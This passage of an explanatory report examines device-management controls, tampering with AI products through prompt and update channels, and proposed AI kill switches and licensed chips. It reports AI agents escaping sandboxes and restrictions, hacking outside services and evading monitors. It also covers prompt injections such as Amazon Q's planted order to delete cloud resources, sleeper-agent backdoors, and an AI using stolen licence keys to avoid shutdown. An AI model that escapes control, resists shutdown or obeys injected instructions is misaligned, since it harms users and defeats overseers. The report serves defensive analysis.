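| Phishing-resistant login | Not affected | Not affected | Likely prevented | Likely prevented | Possibly prevented |
| Narrow, temporary roles | Reduced | Not affected | Possibly reduced | Reduced | Possibly reduced |
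| Multi-admin approval | Not affected | Not affected | Possibly reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Cap on high-impact commands | Not affected | Not affected | Possibly reduced | Possibly reduced | Reduced |
| Delay or recovery image on the device | Not affected | Reduced | Reduced | Not affected | Reduced |
| Independent accounts, backups and communications | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

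The entries for Kaseya depend on where the controls run. The attackers controlled the VSA servers that issued the commands, so they could probably have bypassed an approval rule or cap on those servers. A delay enforced by the management agents on clients' computers would have been harder to avoid. The MSPs could not have cut their servers off from the internet, because the agents had to reach those servers over it. They would have had to restrict the vulnerable pages to known IP addresses, which might have been difficult for clients whose addresses changed.

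Controls on commands would have helped SolarWinds' customers least, because their administrators willingly installed the malicious update. A second administrator asked to approve it would have seen a genuine signature and probably agreed. Limits on the Orion server itself would have protected them more.

The Viasat and Stryker entries are the least certain because nobody has explained how either set of intruders obtained a working login. Viasat already had a gateway between the internet and its management network, and the intruders came through it, so the network separation in the table means further barriers between the gateway and the modems.

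### What the measures cost

Approval slows urgent work. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so an administrator who needs a quick answer has to call someone. In March 2026, a Microsoft employee said the company was looking into notifications. The delay is tolerable for a lost laptop, which the help desk can lock first. It is more dangerous during an attack, when defenders may need to send a script to every computer within minutes. Microsoft suggests preparing an emergency route and reviewing any changes afterwards, but an intruder may also find that route.

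Approval can also interfere with patching. On 26 March 2026, a change at Microsoft unexpectedly made the approval rules block automated tools, and Patch My PC's software could no longer create or update some applications. Microsoft released a fix, but some customers still had problems in early April and had to remove the approval rule for apps temporarily so that patching would work. Microsoft was then displaying a banner in the console that encouraged customers to use approval.

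An approver who sees many harmless requests may start accepting them without reading them. Requiring approval for every type of change, as Reinhard recommends, closes more gaps but produces more requests. Microsoft's advice to start with wipes and changes to administrator roles seems better for most organizations, because those requests should be rare enough for someone to read carefully. CISA's 2025 guidance warned that choosing the wrong approvers could let through unauthorized scripts or apps.

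Microsoft (2026) says it is testing an AI tool that assesses the risk of Windows scripts and shows its recommendation to the approver. The tool may catch dangerous code that a busy administrator would miss. But an approver who trusts it too much would go from approving scripts out of habit to following the tool's recommendations out of habit.

Small firms may not have a second administrator. One person can hold two accounts, which meets the software's requirement but gives little protection if an intruder takes over that person's computer. An MSP could act as the second approver, but the firm would then rely on another company that attackers like to target. A cap may suit these firms better, because it requires a second person only when someone tries to exceed it. An owner who wipes two laptops a year could set it very low.

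### How many organizations use them

There is little reliable evidence on adoption. Microsoft does not seem to have published how many tenants require a second approver for wipes. TrustedSec, the security firm that published Perez's guide, describes an Intune administrator who works from an ordinary laptop, holds the role permanently and can wipe devices without anyone's approval. The description is plausible, but it doesn't show how common such arrangements are.

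Evidence from studies and real attacks supports hardware keys, but there seems to be no published trial comparing similar organizations with and without approval rules or wipe caps. For caps, calculating how many devices an intruder could wipe is a reasonable substitute for a trial, as long as the intruder cannot lift the cap. An organization can learn more about its approval rules by asking a trusted tester with Global Administrator rights to try to wipe a few spare laptops without a second person's approval, and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

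## AI systems altered through their update and instruction channels

Companies that offer AI systems update and configure them from one place, much as an IT department does with laptops. Between May 2025 and October 2026, at least five unauthorized changes reached users of AI products through these channels. Two were written instructions to the AI, and the other three were altered software.

### What a provider can change

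A model's behaviour depends first on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The provider usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. An AI agent also has tool permissions, which determine whether it can read files, run commands or delete a server. Users reach the model through ordinary software, such as a website, an extension in a programmer's editor, or a library that passes requests to the model.

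How quickly a change spreads depends on where each part runs.

| Part | On the provider's servers | On the customer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A new version can answer every user as soon as the provider switches to it | A downloaded model stays the same until the customer replaces it |
| System prompt | A change can apply to everyone's next request | A change needs an installed update |
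| Tool permissions | The provider can add or withdraw tools for everyone | Local settings apply, though an update may change the defaults |
| Surrounding software | A change reaches users the next time they connect | Only people who install the update receive it, though many tools do so automatically |

In many coding assistants, the model runs on the provider's servers, while an extension on the programmer's computer sends it instructions and gives it access to files. An intruder who alters the extension can therefore redirect the assistant without changing the model.

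None of the five unauthorized changes affected a model's weights, but a legitimate update has shown how many users such a change can reach. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it made the model flatter users.

Deliberately altered weights would be harder to detect than an altered prompt, because a reviewer can read a prompt but cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it, much as a test of SolarWinds' update could have missed the backdoor while it was dormant.

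### Grok, May 2025: one edit to a system prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorization, according to the xAI statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The change affected users without their having to install anything. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa even when users had asked about something else, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes.

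xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated its policies. It also said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not disclose who had done it or how. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but chatbots often invent such details.

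xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. It also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and constant monitoring to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. Publication helps outsiders to spot a questionable instruction, but it doesn't prove that the live system uses the published text. An employee who can bypass review could change the live prompt and leave the public copy alone.

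xAI had already blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. Then, in July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI traced them to an update that had been live for about 16 hours. That update was the company's own, so rules against unauthorized changes would not have prevented it. A staged rollout might have.

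### Amazon Q, July 2025: an order to delete files

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, explains that a credential in the extension's build system had broader rights than it needed. An outsider used the credential to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. CyberInsider dates the outsider's first known change to 13 July, based on GitHub records that the security researcher Michael Bargury examined.

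The code included an instruction for the assistant to clean the system by deleting local files, then removing storage, servers and user accounts from the customer's cloud, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). Programmers often give such assistants access to their cloud logins, so the assistant might already have had permission to do this.

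AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so customers' systems were unchanged. The attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", and TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* says the code was reportedly meant as a warning. It is unclear whether the attacker made the error on purpose.

BleepingComputer reported at the time that the extension had nearly a million installations. That number is an upper limit on the attack's reach, because it covers every version and not everyone would have installed 1.84.0.

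AWS publicly acknowledged the problem on 23 July, almost a week after the release. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticized the delay. AWS's bulletin first said that someone had attempted a change and that AWS had found no effect on end users. A revision two days later confirmed that customers had received the malicious code. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean 1.85.0, but the old version remained on customers' computers until they updated.

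### Tampered AI tools in 2026

Cline is an AI coding agent with a command-line version. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered release of that version, 2.3.0, on npm, the JavaScript package collection. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the main program was unchanged from the previous release, but installing the altered release also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

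The theft began with an AI agent that Cline's makers had set up in December to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an outsider could write a report that made it run commands of their choice. From there, the outsider could reach the credentials used to publish releases. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. The management page showed no active credentials, so the staff believed they had finished.

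The security firm StepSecurity detected the altered release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline took almost eight hours to replace it, and by then users had downloaded it about 4,000 times. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate software that poses no security risk. CSO Online's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* (2026) describes the unwanted installation as potentially extremely dangerous, because OpenClaw has broad access to the computer and to messaging services. Rizwan's description seems too generous. The attacker did no known damage, but could have used the same route to install hostile software.

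LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many different AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. These versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers had probably stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that ran in the environment where those credentials were kept. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, acknowledge that this shared environment increased the scope of the compromise.

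Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM said the files were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) relays a count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are the most credible, because it runs the collection and received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload, so it can hardly have acted on one after 40. Its figures imply an average rate of:

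119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 downloads a minute

At that rate, removing the files the moment the first complaint arrived would have prevented about 57,000 downloads, or fewer than half. There were probably far fewer affected computers than downloads, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

Users escaped the malware if they had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had set their software to keep using a particular earlier version. LiteLLM's official server package did this, and its hosted service was also unaffected. But Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version settings that allowed the altered versions. Someone who had never heard of LiteLLM could therefore have received the malware by installing an AI agent that depended on it.

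The most recent case involved Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX. On 29 October 2026, its extension marketplace distributed altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The copies were designed to give an attacker lasting remote access. Cursor's *Security notice* says they were available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) initially reported that the altered extension was on Open VSX, a separate marketplace. Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026) gives Cursor's later, more specific explanation that it was on the storage system that supplied Cursor's own marketplace.

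The attackers started with a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code*, the key gave them access to past sessions with Cursor's coding agent, some of which contained passwords and other credentials. They used these credentials to enter Cursor's internal tools, where they found another that let them alter the marketplace. A coding agent may read or receive secrets while it works, so its session records need as much protection as a password file.

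Remote access failed on most computers because the malicious code had errors and turning on the necessary service required administrator rights. The extension still installed the attacker's login key and sent details of the computer to the attacker's server. Cursor closed the marketplace while it checked for other altered extensions, and had the attacker's server taken offline. It also warned that uninstalling the extension might leave the malicious programs running.

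### Written instructions compared with malicious code

The LiteLLM and Cursor attacks resembled earlier attacks on ordinary software. In each, an attacker stole a credential, altered a package and waited for people to install it, without needing an AI model to follow an instruction. The Grok, Amazon Q and Cline cases depended on a model treating text as an instruction, a weakness that most managed devices do not have.

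A malicious program has to include a method for causing damage, as AcidRain did for Viasat's modems, but an instruction to an AI agent does not, because the agent can look around the computer and choose suitable commands. The same few sentences may then work on many different systems if the agent has the necessary permissions.

Such text may also pass checks built for code. The vendor's signature on the release would still be valid, and a scanner that looks for known malicious programs may not flag a paragraph of English. If the agent follows the text, a program the user trusts issues the destructive commands. CrowdStrike released detection rules without a staged rollout in 2024 because it did not treat them as code either.

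A careful reviewer could have noticed an order to delete a customer's cloud servers, but people do not always see the same text as the model. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that Amazon Q could run some commands from a malicious file without asking the user, and that invisible characters could hide those commands. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Forever Security described a text file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. An update channel could deliver the same text to every user, not only to the computers a planted file reaches.

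Instructions are less dependable than code because a model may misunderstand or refuse a malicious order, or the assistant may ask the user to confirm it. AWS does not seem to have published a test of how often Amazon Q would have obeyed the instruction without the syntax error. Restricting the agent's permissions is a safer defence than relying on its judgement, because an agent without permission to delete cloud servers cannot delete them, whatever its prompt contains.

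### How much damage, and how quickly it can be repaired

The known damage from these five cases was much smaller than at Stryker or Viasat. LiteLLM was probably the worst, because the malware stole secrets that could give access to other systems. Some of the others did little harm only because the attackers made mistakes. The LiteLLM attack was also discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed, which drew attention to it.

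Hosted systems are also much easier to repair than wiped devices. A provider can restore an old system prompt within minutes, and the correction reaches everyone without technicians visiting or customers installing anything. The same central control would let the provider halt the system for all its users.

Noticing the problem usually takes longer than fixing it. Suppose a provider needs two hours to notice a malicious prompt and five minutes to replace it. Halving the repair time would shorten the 125-minute exposure by 2%, while halving the detection time would shorten it by 48%. Restoring the prompt stops a chatbot from giving strange answers, but it does not reverse what an AI agent has already done. Files the agent deleted stay deleted unless the customer has a backup.

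Users of installed tools can protect themselves by delaying updates. PyPI recommends setting package installers to ignore anything published in the last few days, and gives three days as an example. A three-day delay would have avoided the altered versions of Cline, LiteLLM and the Claude Code extension, assuming the tools that installed them allowed the delay. It would have been too short for Amazon Q, whose altered release remained available for almost a week.

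Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI suggests letting those through separately. A harder problem is that someone has to find the malware during the wait. An automated scanner caught the Cline release within minutes, but people who had installed LiteLLM noticed the problem because their computers were crashing. If everyone waited three days, malware that scanners missed might go unnoticed until the wait was over.

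Customers of a hosted system generally cannot delay an update, because the provider decides when a new prompt or model takes effect. Some providers let software developers keep using a model version identified by its release date, which protects them from unexpected updates. This offers less protection against an intruder in the provider's systems, who may be able to change what runs under that version's name.

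## Would a central stop channel for AI be a single point of compromise?

A company that hosts an AI model can usually switch it off for every user as quickly as it can change the model's instructions. Some members of Congress, campaigners and researchers want a broader stop channel that covers several companies' models at once, or the chips those models run on. An intruder might take over such a channel, as others took over Viasat's network and Stryker's console. The damage would depend on whether the channel could only stop AI systems or could also change them, and on what those systems did when the channel failed.

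### What companies can already stop

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions through a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference (use of a trained model to produce answers) that involved tools, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

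The company could do this alone because it ran the models itself, but the first step went badly. The training run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had changed its emergency procedures after a security incident in July. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule already covered the September run, the stop took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

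Detection may be a bigger problem than speed. Anthropic tested its own AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time, and half were never caught.

Businesses can also buy a console for stopping the AI agents they use, such as Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, everything in a company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it.

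None of these controls reaches a copy of a model that somebody else has downloaded or stolen and runs on other computers.

### What the law requires

No US federal law seems to require a remote off switch for AI models or chips. The bill closest to passing, the Chip Security Act, would instead direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that exporters could prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. In November the White House had not endorsed the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

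Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors in the House, earlier led a proposal that would also have stopped diverted chips from starting up, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their own models. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if unintended AI behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so officials might first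 tell the company to limit access. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that a company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not seem to have become law. On 20 October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still described kill switches as something lawmakers wanted, and thought it dangerously unclear who would use them and what they would shut off. California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act more narrowly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, which doesn't create a channel shared by several companies.

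Even without a kill switch law, a US government order has already led to the shutdown of two AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable by 1 July (Fortune, 2026).

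### The case for one channel

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that emergencies leave no time to persuade people to act. A developer that notices a serious problem in another's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and convince them. A regulator with evidence of an imminent disaster might have to stop several companies at once.

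This argument is stronger when every copy of a model must be stopped. If a system can copy itself, one surviving copy may be nearly as dangerous as ten. Suppose ten companies run copies of a dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of stopping its copies within an hour. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A single channel that works 90% of the time would stop every copy in 90% of emergencies and none in the other 10%.

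A channel built into chips could also reach copies whose location nobody knows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments or an international body should be able to pause large-scale AI development this way, even after the chips are in use. This works only if nearly all advanced chips contain the mechanism, which would require countries to coordinate. Chips already in data centres would be unaffected unless their owners could add the mechanism later.

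### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, rejects remote off switches altogether. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a reply in August 2025 after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its products, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

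Reber argued that kill switches and backdoors "create single points of failure" and would be a gift to hackers. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that uses its processors, so a hijacked switch in every processor could disrupt these systems as well as chatbots. Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined public confidence.

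Reber also compared a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. In 2010, an intruder used a very similar system against Texas Auto Center's customers.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to argue this, because Chinese customers would be less likely to buy a chip that the US government could switch off, but attacks on other remote management systems support its security argument. Nvidia's statement also claimed that remote wipe on phones is different because it is optional software under the user's control, which is less convincing. Stryker chose and controlled Intune, and intruders still used it to erase the company's devices. The real advantage of optional software is that the owner can remove it after an attack, which is impossible with a circuit.

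The statement also gives little detail about how an off switch might work. Most of its objections apply to a chip that must shut down whenever someone sends a command. They apply less clearly to a chip that stops only if nobody renews its permission to run.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Two 2024 reports did much to develop this idea. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed chips with an operating licence, and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* considered whether built-in controls could let companies export chips that the rules would otherwise block. According to Axios, CNAS acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

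James Petrie has since published two designs. The earlier one, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), uses firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, to disable the chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie thought existing chips might support this within a year if they could verify new firmware, reject older versions and store data securely. He acknowledged that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat the system, though repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be difficult.

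The later design, in Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, puts the check into the chip's circuits. Each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block controls some operation the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. The licence works as follows:

1. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that issues licences.
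2. The authority signs a licence for that number with its secret key.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. To run a chip without permission, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

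He chose expiring licences because an off signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown location. Anyone who expected a live stop command could block it by unplugging the network cable, so it is less complete than its supporters suggest. With an expiring licence, a chip that loses contact eventually stops.

Petrie acknowledges several problems. Someone involved in designing or making the chip could add a backdoor to the security blocks, so he recommends independent audits and taking apart a sample of finished chips. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate use. Operators of isolated data centres may object to sending out even the roughly 10 kilobytes of data required for a renewal. Hardware also takes years to design, and replacing old chips with new ones takes years more.

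### Who could seize the channel

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, so an intruder in its network could not switch off a model but might be able to send a false order. Companies under pressure to act quickly could then shut down their own systems, much as help desks have reset passwords for convincing impostors. Anthropic complied within hours with a government letter that gave no specific details of the security concern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A forged letter would probably lack those details too, so their absence might not help a company recognize it as fake.

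A company can guard against forged orders by calling an official on a number it already has. A clear legal process would also help, because staff could check an order against the required form and evidence. Anthropic and Rozenshtein both want Congress to create such a process, though mainly to prevent arbitrary orders.

The rightful holder of the channel may also use it badly. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the security problem was serious or trivial, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The think tank CEPA says the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a federal kill switch was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. The June case partly supports him, but it also shows that the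 government can force a shutdown under laws written for other purposes. Without a kill switch law, officials still have that power, with fewer rules for using it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. An intruder in a stop channel could therefore be one of the AI systems the channel is meant to stop, so the accounts and computers that control it must be out of those systems' reach. This may be hard for a company whose AI agents write and maintain much of its software. OpenAI also wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. An agent that learned to fool the monitor that triggers these shutdowns might avoid being stopped, or cause other systems to be shut down.

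### An outage or control

An intruder who seizes a channel that can only stop AI systems can cause an outage. The outage could be serious if hospitals or power companies depend on those systems, but the models' weights would remain intact, and the operators could restart the systems after removing the intruder. An intruder who can also send updates can change what the systems do while they appear to work normally, as the altered instructions in Grok and Amazon Q were meant to do. That intruder could also turn off the safeguards that might have revealed the change.

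A monitoring channel gives an intruder less control than either. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports the health and location of its processors but cannot disable them or change their behaviour, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In December 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it already covered more than 100,000 processors. An intruder in the central dashboard could learn where valuable chips were, but to stop them would have to alter the program that customers install and manage on their own computers.

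The power to stop an AI system is hard to separate in practice from the power to change it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could require developers to move users to an earlier version of an affected system. This is sensible in an emergency, but an intruder who gained control of that function could replace a well-protected model with an older one with known weaknesses. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting the function to a short list of versions it still considers safe.

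The firmware version of Petrie's licence has a similar problem. Whoever can sign the chip maker's firmware can remove the licence check or add a live stop command. Nvidia already distributes firmware, so licences would not create this risk, but customers can currently decide when to install an update. A regulator that made updates compulsory and immediate would remove that protection. The version built into the chip's circuits avoids the problem because nobody can rewrite its security blocks after manufacture, but nobody can repair a mistake in them either.

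The table compares what an intruder could do with each kind of channel and what would happen if the channel stopped working. The entries are inferences from the designs.

| Channel | What an intruder could do | If the channel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's controls over the models it hosts | Stop the models, and often change their instructions or version | Models keep running until staff find another way to stop them |
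| Console for a company's AI agents | Halt the agents and block their credentials | Agents keep running |
| Government order that a provider carries out | Deceive the provider into a shutdown | Provider has to decide for itself |
| Live stop command built into chips | Halt every chip that is online | Chips keep running |
| Renewable licence in firmware | Withhold renewals or, with the maker's signing key, change how the chips work | Chips stop as their licences run out |
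| Renewable licence in circuits | Withhold renewals | Chips stop as their licences run out |

Volume limits like those on Britain's smart meters fit an AI stop channel poorly, because a strict limit would prevent it from halting everything at once, which is part of its purpose. Requiring a second approver is more practical for the largest stops. A provider could let one person halt a single model and require two people to halt them all, if both are always on call.

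### An outage at the licence server

Suppose that 100,000 chips have 30-day licences that expire evenly through the month, and that each owner renews only when a licence runs out. About 3,333 licences expire every day. If the licence server fails for three days, the loss is:

100,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = 10,000 chips, or 10%

Now suppose that owners have to renew 15 days early, and each renewal restores the full 30 days. Every chip then has at least 15 days left when the server fails, so a three-day outage stops none of them. Longer outages would stop these shares of the chips:

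| Length of outage | Renewed at expiry | Renewed 15 days early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 0% |
| 15 days | 50% | 0% |
| 20 days | 67% | 33% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

The table also shows how slowly licences work in an emergency. An authority that stopped issuing renewals would see no effect for 15 days under the safer rule, and would need 30 days to stop every chip. Any period that protects owners from an outage also delays the stop of a dangerous AI system. A seven-day licence with daily renewal is a reasonable middle course, because it would survive an outage of up to six days and still stop every chip within a week.

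A hijacked live stop command would disable chips much faster than a hijacked licence server. If it spread as fast as intruders wiped Stryker's devices, about 7.4 a second, it would reach 100,000 chips in less than four hours. If it spread as fast as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers, it would take under a minute. An emergency channel would presumably work within minutes, since speed is the reason for building it. If an intruder took over the licence server and refused renewals, defenders would have up to 15 days to regain control or set up a replacement.

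These calculations assume that the chips stay switched on. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero whenever a chip powers up, so a chip that restarts during an outage cannot resume work, even if its last licence had weeks to run. If owners restarted 5% of the chips for maintenance during the three days, 5,000 would be unusable under either renewal rule. An attacker who could cut a data centre's power as well as its link to the licence server could stop the whole site. Owners probably could not store spare licences, because each one is issued for a number that the chip has just generated.

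Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite, or carrying them to the data centre on storage devices, if the network fails. A less drastic penalty for an expired licence would also help. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that may let a chip keep running at reduced capacity after they expire. A hospital could then keep its most important services going during an outage, but a dangerous AI system could also keep running.

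### Stolen and lost licence keys

Someone who steals the authority's secret key cannot use it to switch chips off, because the chips accept no such order. The thief can, however, issue unlimited valid licences to keep chips running after the authority has tried to stop them. Smugglers could use the key to run stolen chips, and an AI system that obtained it could protect the chips it was running on. The authority might not notice, since a chip with a forged licence does not need to contact it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also name forged licences as a key risk.

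Recovering from the theft of a private key would be difficult in the 2025 design. The matching public key is built into the circuit so that an attacker can't replace it, which Anderson and Fuloria feared might happen with smart meters. But the authority couldn't replace it either, so a stolen key might remain useful for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches. If 100,000 chips came in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would free 5,000 of them from control.

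If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the authority could never issue another licence, and the chips would stop permanently. Keeping backups in several places makes this less likely but gives a thief more places to steal the key from.

Petrie's other remedy is to divide the power to sign among several independent parties. Suppose there are five, and each has a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen and a separate 1% chance of losing it. The number of parties that must sign determines which accident is more dangerous:

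- If any one can sign alone, the yearly chance that a thief can forge licences is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, but losing the ability to issue them is almost impossible.
- If all five must sign, forgery is almost impossible, but there is a 4.9% chance that a lost key stops every chip.
- If three of the five must sign, either failure has a chance of only about one in 100,000.

The last figure holds only if the parties don't share a weakness, such as the same product for storing keys.

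The number of signatures required also determines who can lawfully halt the chips. If three of five parties had to sign, renewals would stop only when three refused. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut down every chip by not signing. Petrie leaves the choice of parties open, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement. A government that held one of five compulsory keys could use it to demand concessions from the other four parties.
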